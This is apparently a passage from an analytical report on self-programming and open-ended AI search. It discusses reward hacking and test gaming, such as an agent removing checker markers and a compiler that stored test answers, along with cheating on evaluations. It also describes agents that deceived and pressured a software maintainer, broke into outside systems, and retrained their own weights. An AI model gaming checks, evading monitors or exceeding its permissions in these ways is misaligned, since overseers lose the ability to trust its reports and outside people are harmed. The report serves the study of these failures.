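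The main example of searching without a fixed goal is biological evolution. It selected organisms for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. People then developed aims of their own and invented contraception, so what a search produces may not pursue what the search selected for. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, such as art and justice, depends on this freedom to pursue other aims. This is a weak reason not to insist on complete control over what a search produces, because it rests on a single case and the people who approve of the outcome are part of it.

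The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads badly damaged other wildlife and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to find out more. One is to stop an open-ended search partway, make several copies, and continue each with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. Another is to search for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. Comparing the number of behaviours found with and without this restriction would measure how much safety limits the search in that setting. The researchers report no results and make few firm recommendations.

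Sheth and colleagues argue from the definition itself. If results are novel in the sense of Hughes and colleagues, then whatever an observer knows today, some later result will be harder to predict than those before it. A safety check may therefore not hold for long. Let *R*ₜ(*A*) be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from a result *A*, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. The check fails if

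$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon \quad\text{for some } t < t' < t^*,$$

that is, if an earlier result is safe enough but a later one isn't.

The definition implies that the results will be unpredictable, but not that they will be dangerous. A system could produce more and more surprising proofs about prime numbers without harming anybody. The danger depends on the subject and on what the system can do with its results. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps studying the results gets better at predicting them, which offers some help. This supports Sheth and colleagues' call for continuous checks instead of a single one before release.

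They also suggest limiting the search itself. One option is to allow only behaviours within a certain distance of those already known to be safe. If the set of safe behaviours stays fixed, this limits how far the search can go, but the search will eventually stop finding anything very new. Another option is to limit how much each result may differ from the last. This gives people time to keep up, but many small changes can still add up to a large one.

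Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety, speed and novelty trade off against each other, so that improving any two must make the third worse. They don't measure this trade-off, but argue for it using the example of OpenClaw, an agent whose public collection of add-on skills reportedly grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. The example shows that a system can grow faster than people make it safe, but it doesn't show that this is unavoidable.

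The maze experiments suggest that the trade-off isn't universal. Novelty search did far better when outer walls limited where a robot could go, because the walls excluded only useless places. A restriction excludes more of value when harmful and valuable results lie close together, as they may in research on viruses, where one discovery can help people make either a vaccine or a weapon.

Sheth and colleagues also answer three objections:

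- Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one.
- Others point out that open-ended search can make AI safer, for instance by finding unusual inputs that make a model fail. Sheth and colleagues accept this, but note that the same search can produce new failures of its own.
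- Sceptics say that restrictions may not work, or may spoil what makes the search useful. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want the risks studied early, and strict limits only where a failure could be severe or irreversible. They would allow more freedom in art or games than in robotics or drug discovery.

Hughes and colleagues see less of a conflict, because they regard keeping people informed as necessary for usefulness as well as safety. If people can no longer understand a system's results, they can't guide it safely, and by the definition it is no longer open-ended for them either. This gives builders a good reason to care about understanding, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A system can go on producing results after it stops being open-ended for people, and its owners may still profit from results nobody understands.

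## Changes that pass the test without doing the task

People who can't follow a system's changes have to rely on its score, but the score can rise even when the work doesn't improve. Researchers call this reward hacking or test gaming. A rule that keeps whatever scores best can produce it, even if nobody intends it.

Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of its tasks, and its improver proposes two changes. One adds a better search tool, which lets the agent solve 43%. The other alters the report that the scorer reads so that every task looks solved. The second version scores 100%, so the rule keeps it, although it solves no more tasks than before.

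Precautions against luck don't help, because a rerun will give 100% again. Under a stricter test, using the sample-size formula behind the Statistical Gödel Machine, it takes only about 66 examples to confirm the false jump from 40% to 100%, but about 26,000 to confirm a real gain of 3 points.

Such changes can dominate a search even when they are rare. If one proposal in 1,000 is of this kind, a search that makes 1,000 proposals has a 63% chance of meeting at least one. A search that always builds on its best version will then keep building on that one, because nothing can score above 100%. The Darwin Gödel Machine can still choose other versions, because its selection formula gives a version with full marks only about twice the weight of an equally unexplored version that solves half its tasks.

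Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, describe a search that made this choice. The researchers, at Weco AI, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent could run one set of tests, and the researchers kept another set hidden. One version, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected a later version, a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

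### Editing code next to the test

Codex was writing a separate program, so its fake compiler spoiled only one task. Gaming the test is easier and more damaging when a system edits its own code. The scorer relies on the scaffold to run the tools, write the logs and format the answers, so an edit to any of these steps can change the score without changing the work. Such an edit is often short, and deleting a few lines of logging takes less effort than inventing a better way to find bugs. The edit then affects every task the agent attempts, and all the agent's descendants inherit it.

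EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic passed the test without doing the task. Lenat protected part of the program, which helps, but even a protected scorer has to read something the system has produced.

### Cases from digital evolution

Digital evolution covers evolutionary search, including novelty search, and simulated organisms that compete to survive without being scored. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked people in the field for stories of unexpected results and published 32 from 90 submissions.

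In some cases, the score measured the wrong thing. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over. Another group used GenProg, a program that evolves changes to faulty software, to repair a sorting program. Their tests only checked whether the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed.

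In another GenProg experiment, many programs that plainly didn't work suddenly had perfect scores after several generations. One of them had deleted the files containing the correct answers, which the scoring code compared with each program's output. When the files were missing, the code gave every program full marks.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently under test. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. In response, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that raised their copying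 speed, so they had a fair chance of looking slow during the test. He solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would copy faster than its ancestors. Selection alone produced the organisms' behaviour, without any awareness of the test.

We can't tell from the collection how often this happens, because the editors picked good stories and nobody counted the uneventful experiments. However, Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended score and the actual one is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users.

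A sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, adds 26 cases from other kinds of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. In one, an agent playing the video game Pokémon Red earned a reward whenever the screen looked unlike earlier screens. It left the first room, as its designer had hoped, but then stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

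Similar behaviour has appeared in automated research that uses foundation models. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and produces a paper. In some cases, which the paper does not count, an experiment exceeded the researchers' time limit and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. These edits were a way around a constraint and did not involve a false score, and they were to an experiment's code, not the system's own. But a few of the system's ideas for language models did produce false scores, because they leaked part of the text that the model had to predict.

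The same freedom was sometimes useful. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one group of experiments, and every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the mistake.

### The experiment on invented tool use

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a change to the agent's own code defeated the test. The problem began with the foundation model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool, when its input grew very long. In one log, it wrote that six tests of a database component had passed, gave the running time and explained what each test confirmed, although none of them had run. Sakana AI explains that such logs became part of the agent's later input, so the agent carried on as if its changes had passed.

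Zhang and colleagues then ran the system to try to fix this fault. Each new version attempted three SWE-bench tasks. They considered three enough because a version that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others. On each task, a version could earn up to 1 point for a log free of invented tool use. If the log had none, the version could earn up to 1 more point for using real tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

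To detect faked tool calls, the researchers relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever a tool really ran. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the checking code while the agent modified itself, because they had found that the agent gamed the check more often when it could see the code.

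The run lasted 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67, which fits full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use so that invented calls were easier to detect, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported result from the model's text if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider version 96 a partial solution, reached without gaming the test.

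Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. The second change removed the markers, against the instructions, and recorded tool use in another format. The checker found no markers and so reported no invented tool use, but the fault was still there. Comments in the new code describe the change as a move to a structured format, which a reader unaware of the checker might have taken for tidying up. The model may have been trying to get past the checker, or it may have only been tidying up. A rule that selects by score treats both cases the same way, and would have ranked version 114 above version 96.

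Hiding the checker was not enough here because it depended on markers in code that the agent could edit. Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers in "some cases", and Zhang and colleagues describe one in detail, but it is unclear how common this was.

### How often agents game tests

Published rates vary greatly, partly because researchers count different things. Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench* measures the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features but require nothing beyond the specification.

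In about 2,000 runs, the agents generally passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on the search method. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

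Much of this gap comes from ordinary bad work. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate tricks like the stored answers were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. They also ran a different set of tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The tests used in its development had checked only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although it isn't cheating in the usual sense.

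An earlier study by the same group counts an attempt as gaming if the visible measure improves and the real one doesn't. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar criterion to AIDE², a system that rewrites its own research agent.

| Study | What counts as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 43 pieces of code for graphics processors | The code runs faster alone but doesn't speed up the training of a model | 73.8% |
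| Zhao and colleagues, 10 programming-contest problems | The score rises on visible cases but not on the full set | 46.8% |
| Srikanth and colleagues, first version of the agent | Faster code alone, with too little gain in training | 55% |
| The same agent, version 47 | The same | 39% |
| The same agent, version 85 | The same | 32% |
| A research agent built by people | The same | 39% |

The 73.8% probably includes many honest changes whose effect on training was too small to measure. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, which normal variation in timing can hide. The trend within the runs is more telling. The share of tasks with visible gains exceeded the share with real gains by 26.4 points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. This fits the selection argument, since real gains become scarce while the search keeps rewarding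 any rise in the score.

Zhao and colleagues also had the model review its own work for signs of gaming. On the graphics code, a review after 15% of steps lowered the rate of gaming from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps barely changed it. There is no obvious reason why only 15% would work, so this may be chance. Reviewing every improvement lowered the rate to 59.1% on the graphics code but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the contest problems.

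The fall in gaming from 55% to 32% in AIDE² is the most relevant result for self-programming systems, and it is encouraging. Over eight days, the system produced 99 new versions of its agent and accepted seven of them. The agent saw one score on each task, but acceptance depended on a hidden score, so a trick that raised only the visible score didn't help a version get accepted. The researchers never selected for less gaming, and they measured it on a kind of task that the run had not used.

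Still, the fall amounts to 9 of 38 test cases, all from one line of descent, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes caused it. Version 85's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will determine the score and that robust solutions are better. Version 85 also has a rule meant to avoid picking lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

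Version 85 also repaired a fault in the scoring. On one task, a single failed case crashed the hidden test for all the other cases, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken test instead of exploiting it. The repair seems justified, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own acceptance test. The loop would also have kept a patch that exploited the test if it had raised the score.

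Stricter definitions give lower rates. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of tool-using agents on which further training by reward raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. The rate also depends on the length of a trial. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) counts a whole series of text games as gamed if the agent exploits a flaw in any one of them, because agents often start doing this only after some experience. An agent that exploited a flaw in 2% of games, independently each time, would be counted as gaming 64% of 50-game series.

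### Whether people can catch it

Sakana AI credits the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive with exposing the missing markers quickly. This is an advantage of keeping old versions, and Ofria's solution also depended on comparing organisms with their ancestors. But somebody still has to inspect the archive, and while a perfect score after two changes gives people a reason to do so, a gain of 4 points by the same means might not. Automated reviewers can also miss a lot. In one collection of recorded attempts that Zhao and colleagues cite, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the gaming. Sakana AI says that more work is needed to prevent such changes.

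Held-out tasks expose another large group of cases. The fake compiler failed every hidden test because its stored answers were useless on new programs. But version 114 would probably have passed three new tasks, because the checker would have looked for the same missing markers and again found nothing wrong. New tasks can't reveal a fault in the checker if the same checker scores them. Finding that fault requires separate evidence, such as a record of tool calls kept outside the agent's code.

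A wrong score can be more than a simple mistake by the designer, because correcting one flaw may leave others. Lehman and colleagues tell of a computer scientist, William Punch, who worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why his algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and his team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model, the next result broke a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

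Punch's team had a point, but the physicists were experts with a well-tested model, and correcting one error led to another. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced researchers expect a reward formula to have loopholes, and they advise against fully trusting one even after long testing. Zhang and colleagues had foreseen the specific danger and forbidden the agent to touch the markers. Blaming the designer settles who is responsible without showing how to write a score that has no loopholes.

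### When the system writes its own tests

As a system improves, it needs harder tests, and writing them by hand is slow, so builders have a reason to let the system write them. If its score is the share of its own tests that it passes, the simplest way to raise it is to write easier tests. PowerPlay prevents this by requiring that the previous solver fail each new task, though this rule still allows useless tasks.

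Another precaution is to let one program set tasks for others and reward it for setting tasks of suitable difficulty. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers tried this with simulated robots, using a method called PAIRED. The task-setting program's score was the difference between two agents' results, which should have led it to choose tasks that one agent could do and the other could still learn. But the program could also apply forces to the robots during an attempt, and it appeared to tell the agents apart, though the researchers never fully established how. It pushed the learner harder and made things easier for the other agent, so the difference grew and the training failed.

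A recorded lineage is still useful in a system that writes its own tests, provided the system can't edit the record. But the reviewer has to judge the tests as well as the changes, and a higher score doesn't mean much by itself, because version 50 and version 10 may have been run on different tests. The designer is still responsible for letting the system write the tests, though there may be no single faulty rule to correct.

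Held-out tasks also still work if people write them and keep them from the system. Tests that the system writes are a poor substitute, even if it hides them from its solver, because the same oversight can affect both the tests and the solution. A system that fails to account for invalid programs may write a compiler that accepts them and a thousand tests, none of which contains an invalid program.

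## When the aim is to find out what a system can do

Test gaming is easiest to recognise when someone has specified the task. Researchers had told the Darwin Gödel Machine to leave certain markers alone, so it was clear that something had gone wrong when version 114 removed them. Builders often give looser instructions because they want to learn what a system can do and don't yet know what to ask of it.

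### Two kinds of instruction

Suppose a company has a program that takes nine hours to forecast its sales. The team in charge could tell a coding agent to get the time below two hours without changing the forecast, to edit only the files in one folder, and to stop once it reaches the target. This is a specified task because the team has set a goal, a stopping point and the permitted means. Anyone who reads the log can tell whether the agent followed these instructions.

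The team could instead give the agent an account on the company's computers and tell it to see what it can do with the program. That instruction sets no specific goal, so a faster forecast, a more accurate one or a new program would all count as results. It also has no stopping point, since the forecast's running time can be cut from two hours to one and then to ten minutes. And it doesn't list the permitted methods, because the team hopes for ideas it hasn't had.

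Most real instructions fall in between. The improver in the first hyperagent had a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, with no stated goal or stopping point. The benchmark scores provided the goal, and the fixed number of rounds determined when it stopped.

The people testing a system may also have the open aim without stating it in their instruction. For example, to find out how good a model is at attacking computer networks, a tester may ask it to find one protected piece of data in a simulated network. The model has a definite goal, but the tester wants to know how far it can get and by which routes, so the tester also gives it powerful tools, plenty of time and few restrictions.

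### The compulsive programmer

People worked with this open aim long before they could give it to a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described some of them in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was already known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist.

Weizenbaum contrasted the compulsive programmer with the hard-working professional. The professional wants to solve a problem, prepares at length away from the computer, and may be content to let somebody else operate it. The compulsive programmer sees the problem mainly as a chance to be at the computer. He is usually a superb technician, but his projects have grand and very vague goals. Weizenbaum's examples include a general system that could learn to play any board game, and a system that would make it easier for experts to write even bigger systems.

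Such a project is never finished because nobody has said what the finished program should do. The programmer adds features, repairs the faults that the new features cause, and puts off writing the documentation. Weizenbaum, who compared this kind of programmer to a compulsive gambler, thought that a program built this way, without a theory of its subject, becomes more unstable as it grows.

Weizenbaum based the portrait on what he saw around him and offered no figures. He also conceded that not all hackers were compulsive, and that much of the best system software of the time would not have existed without them. Exploring without a definite purpose had therefore produced unrequested software that many people wanted.

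Weizenbaum's compulsive programmer typed in each change himself and watched what it did, usually on a single machine. In a self-programming system, the person sets up the search and the system makes the changes, possibly hundreds of them before anybody looks. That person need not be compulsive, since a careful professional may have a good reason for the same open aim.

### Why a timid test misleads

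Timid testing makes a system look weaker than it is. If the system lacks a tool that a real user would have, its failure may show only that the tool was missing. A tester who had seen the Darwin Gödel Machine's model only with its first scaffold would have underestimated the score that model could reach on SWE-bench by 30 points.

Testers can also miss an ability by making too few runs. If an ability appears in 5% of runs, a tester who makes ten runs has a 60% chance of never seeing it. With 122 runs, that chance falls to 0.2%.

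Such errors matter most for dangerous abilities. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters, called classifiers, that block misuse. A test with these protections in place measures them along with the ability, and an attacker may find a way around them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, therefore runs some tests with the filters off and with open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have that access too. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, calls these conditions "deliberately permissive". According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI likewise reduced its models' refusals in a July 2026 cybersecurity test to measure the most the models could do.

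Testing a model too cautiously may lead a company to release it without realising how dangerous it is, but a bolder test may itself do damage.

### Means that nobody listed

A tester who could list every useful method in advance would hardly need the test, so the instruction has to allow methods that nobody has listed. But some unlisted methods are unwanted, such as reading a colleague's mail to find a password. A rule that allows anything not forbidden permits these along with the useful discoveries, while a rule that allows only listed methods excludes both.

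The score doesn't separate them either, because it usually records that the system reached a result and not how. A longer list of forbidden methods helps for a while, but the more open-ended the search, the harder it is to predict what to forbid.

A good objection to this argument is that people follow open instructions all the time without causing trouble. A gardener whose client says "see what you can do with the back garden" doesn't dig up the neighbour's roses, even though nobody has mentioned them. The gardener and the client share a sense of what is normal, which supplies the limits the instruction leaves out.

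The objection is right that the line can be clear enough in practice, but only if the system fills in the unstated limits about as reliably as a gardener does. Foundation models have learned a good deal about such limits in training. But a self-programming system also selects among its own versions, and a version that exceeds an unstated limit may score higher than one that stays within it.

Many unwanted actions are also easy to condemn afterward, but it is much harder to write a rule in advance that prohibits them and still allows the discoveries.

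### Four ways to draw the line

Suppose the forecasting team gives its agent the open instruction. The agent finds that about forty computers in other departments are idle at night and that its account can start jobs on them. It changes its own scaffold to spread the calculation over all forty, and the forecast now takes 15 minutes. The jobs finish long before morning and don't delay anyone's work. The team may think this is the best idea in years, but the company's security staff may be appalled.

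**Authorisation.** AISI uses a test of this kind to measure cheating. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), it counts any action that serves the task's goal and is either out of scope or explicitly prohibited. In the example, nobody had allowed or prohibited the use of the forty computers. If the account's permissions count as authorisation, the agent stayed in scope, but the account may have those permissions only because an administrator forgot to remove them. If only listed means are authorised, the agent went out of scope, but inventing a better forecasting formula would also have been out of scope. The right question is probably what the team would have authorised if the agent had asked, but the team and the security staff would answer it differently.

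**Effects outside the workspace.** This test flags the use of the forty computers because they are outside the agent's folder. It also flags downloading a free software library, because the download leaves a trace in somebody else's records, even though nobody minds. It would not flag an agent that stayed in its folder and switched off its own log to save time, although nobody could then check what the agent had done.

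**Reversibility.** An action can pass this test and still do lasting harm. The agent can delete its files from the forty computers and restore its earlier scaffold, but if one of the jobs copied salary data into a log and a contractor read it, deleting the log wouldn't undo the disclosure. The test also counts against e-mailing the administrator for permission, which can't be undone but was the best thing the agent could have done. In a self-programming system, reversing a change takes more work as time passes, because later versions built on it may have to be removed too.

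**Information for the tester.** The team wanted to find out what the agent could do. It has learned that the agent looks for unused computers, and that the account's permissions are too generous. By this test the action was a success, but so is almost anything surprising. If a tester expects an action with probability *p*, then seeing it provides

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits of information. An action that the tester expects half the time provides one bit, and one that the tester expects once in 1,000 runs provides about ten. Harm does not appear in the formula, so an outrageous action can do better than a useful one. A tester could add the condition that no safer experiment would have given the same information. This helps if a simulation would have served as well, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it.

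Combining the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. Blocking every action that fails any one test would stop the download and the e-mail, but blocking only those that fail all of them would let the agent switch off its log. A failed test works better as a reason for the agent to stop and ask, which in the example would have meant one e-mail and perhaps a day's delay.

### One model with three measurements

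Uncertainty about what counts as a legitimate method can also spoil a test's measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on over 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, to estimate its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

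METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to score better. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it read hidden code that gave the expected answer.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves three as intended, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows its success rate under three ways of treating the cheating, alongside METR's estimates for the real model.

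| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

In the example, the horizon is 16 hours if the tester leaves out the cheating, shorter if the tester counts it as failure, and longer if the tester counts it as success. For the real model, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. With the cheating left out, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because no data remain for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

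METR's usual method is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. An employer deciding how long a programming job to give the model would want something close to this figure, since a job isn't done if the model has merely found the expected answer. But it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Somebody worried about security would want to know what the model can achieve by any means, including cheating, since finding a hidden answer takes skill. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, but that is probably too high even for this purpose, because most real jobs have no hidden answer to find. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three estimates.

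METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores and had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, in which case the result depends on that wording as well as on the model.

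METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring detected this, it would probably detect more serious tendencies too. METR might become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. This makes sense, but it leaves testers unsure whether less cheating is an improvement or a warning sign. METR thinks that finding out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

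### Nineteen actions on the open internet

In METR's test, the unwanted methods mainly damaged the measurement. In OpenAI's July test, the agents harmed an outside company when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Breunig (2026) reports in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* that METR's investigation found the agents were apparently trying to trick the program that scored them.

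AISI had a similar incident later that month. It was comparing two simulated networks, and seven models made 122 attempts at the challenges in them. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. A review found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Other actions included messages meant to persuade people to run malicious code and a public offer to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge.

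AISI gives the totals by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was thus about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, two equally inclined models would differ this much by chance only about one time in fifty. But the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The clean records of the other five models are also weak evidence. If their runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of five has a 13% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

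According to AISI, the agent took these actions to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, describes it as uncertain whether the agent knew that its targets were real. The edited messages don't settle the question, because an agent that believed it was in an exercise would also have had a reason to hide what it had done.

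AISI found several contributing causes in its own setup. A mistake in the prompt led some agents to believe, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. Nobody monitored the runs live or told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI writes that such instructions did not seem clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. Yet only days before the runs began, it had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios gives the rate as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Those figures were a warning that agents might act outside their permitted scope, but only weak evidence that one would deceive strangers.

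Some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the prompt was not the whole cause. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. This mistake is easier to make with a self-programming system, which may change a great deal between tests while its name and permissions stay the same.

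### A maintenance job that changed the model

This kind of surprise can also happen without an open instruction. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave an agent an ordinary repair job, and the agent sometimes replaced the model that powered it. Irregular describes the experiment in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026.

One copy of a foundation model powered a coding agent, and another copy, loaded from the same stored weights, powered the application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, it had to turn a request for a new column containing a rating minus 1.09 into a line of kelp. The application initially scored 0% on held-out queries, as expected for an invented language.

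Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, changing the model's weights or deploying a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, some tests, training software, the weights and a way to deploy a new model.

The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and installed the retrained model. From then on, both the application and any new copy of the agent used the changed weights. Irregular calls this agentic self-modification. It is also self-programming in the narrow sense, since the agent chose the training data and set up the procedure that changed the weights.

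How likely this was depended on the conditions:

- Agents proposed further training more often when they had access to training tools and the weights.
- They proposed it less often when the application itself offered a clear way to fix the fault.
- More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training.
- Agents completed the whole process, including installation, less reliably than they proposed it.

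Irregular also showed that a model updated this way could learn sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the training removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. The change affected every service because they all used the same weights.

Irregular's set-up made this outcome fairly easy, because the agent had everything it needed and training is a natural remedy for a model that can't use a language. The experiment shows that an ordinary repair job can lead to self-modification, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real companies, many of which would not give a maintenance agent access to the weights.

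The four tests are also hard to apply to this case. Irregular points out that training a model and installing a model can each be a legitimate engineering task, although nobody had separately authorised the combined result. The agent could reach the weights, so in one sense it never left its workspace. An administrator could restore the old weights, but could not take back information that the new model had already given to a user. The experiment was certainly informative, which was its purpose.

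### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Some writers think that calling an agent "rogue" misplaces the blame. Caimito Agile Life's *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (2026), a software consultant's blog post, points out that a model's weights cannot scan a network. An agent can do so only because people have connected the model to software that provides tools, passwords and routes into other systems.

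Breunig makes a similar complaint about press coverage of the Hugging Face attack. He thinks it exaggerates the models' agency and hides the people who train and test them. AI companies have spent years making agents more persistent and better at working together, because a coding agent that gives up early disappoints its users. He quotes a job advertisement in which OpenAI describes the intelligence it is building as "persistent" and "proactive". The same qualities help an agent keep looking for a way around an obstacle that its users want it to respect.

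According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to test environments that they or their contractors had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta said Irregular had made the mistake. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had worked around restrictions meant to contain them.

These writers are right about responsibility, because people chose the tools, tasks and restrictions, and a model can't answer for the result. "Rogue" also suggests that an agent has abandoned its task for aims of its own, and neither AISI nor METR describes anything like that. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. That term fits the evidence better, because the agents were pursuing what people had asked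 for.

The set-up does not fully explain the behaviour, though. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and in 112 of the 122 runs no agent took an unsanctioned action. The models may have differed in their inclination to take such actions, but it is hard to be sure because the sample is small and connected. OpenAI's restrictions may have been inadequate, but they meant that the agents had not simply been invited to go wherever they liked.

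It isn't clear how much difference better instructions would have made. AISI thinks the missing instructions contributed, but the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers despite an explicit instruction not to. An experiment could repeat AISI's challenge in a closed network, with and without a sentence that forbids contact with outsiders. If the sentence reduced the rate of unsanctioned actions from 20% of runs to 5%, about 75 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The same design could compare a correct prompt with the faulty one.

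AISI is already adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It writes that good containment should not depend on whether a model respects its limits. These controls fix in advance what the agent can reach, but within those limits it may try any method, including ones nobody listed. The tests become somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker would not face the same limits.

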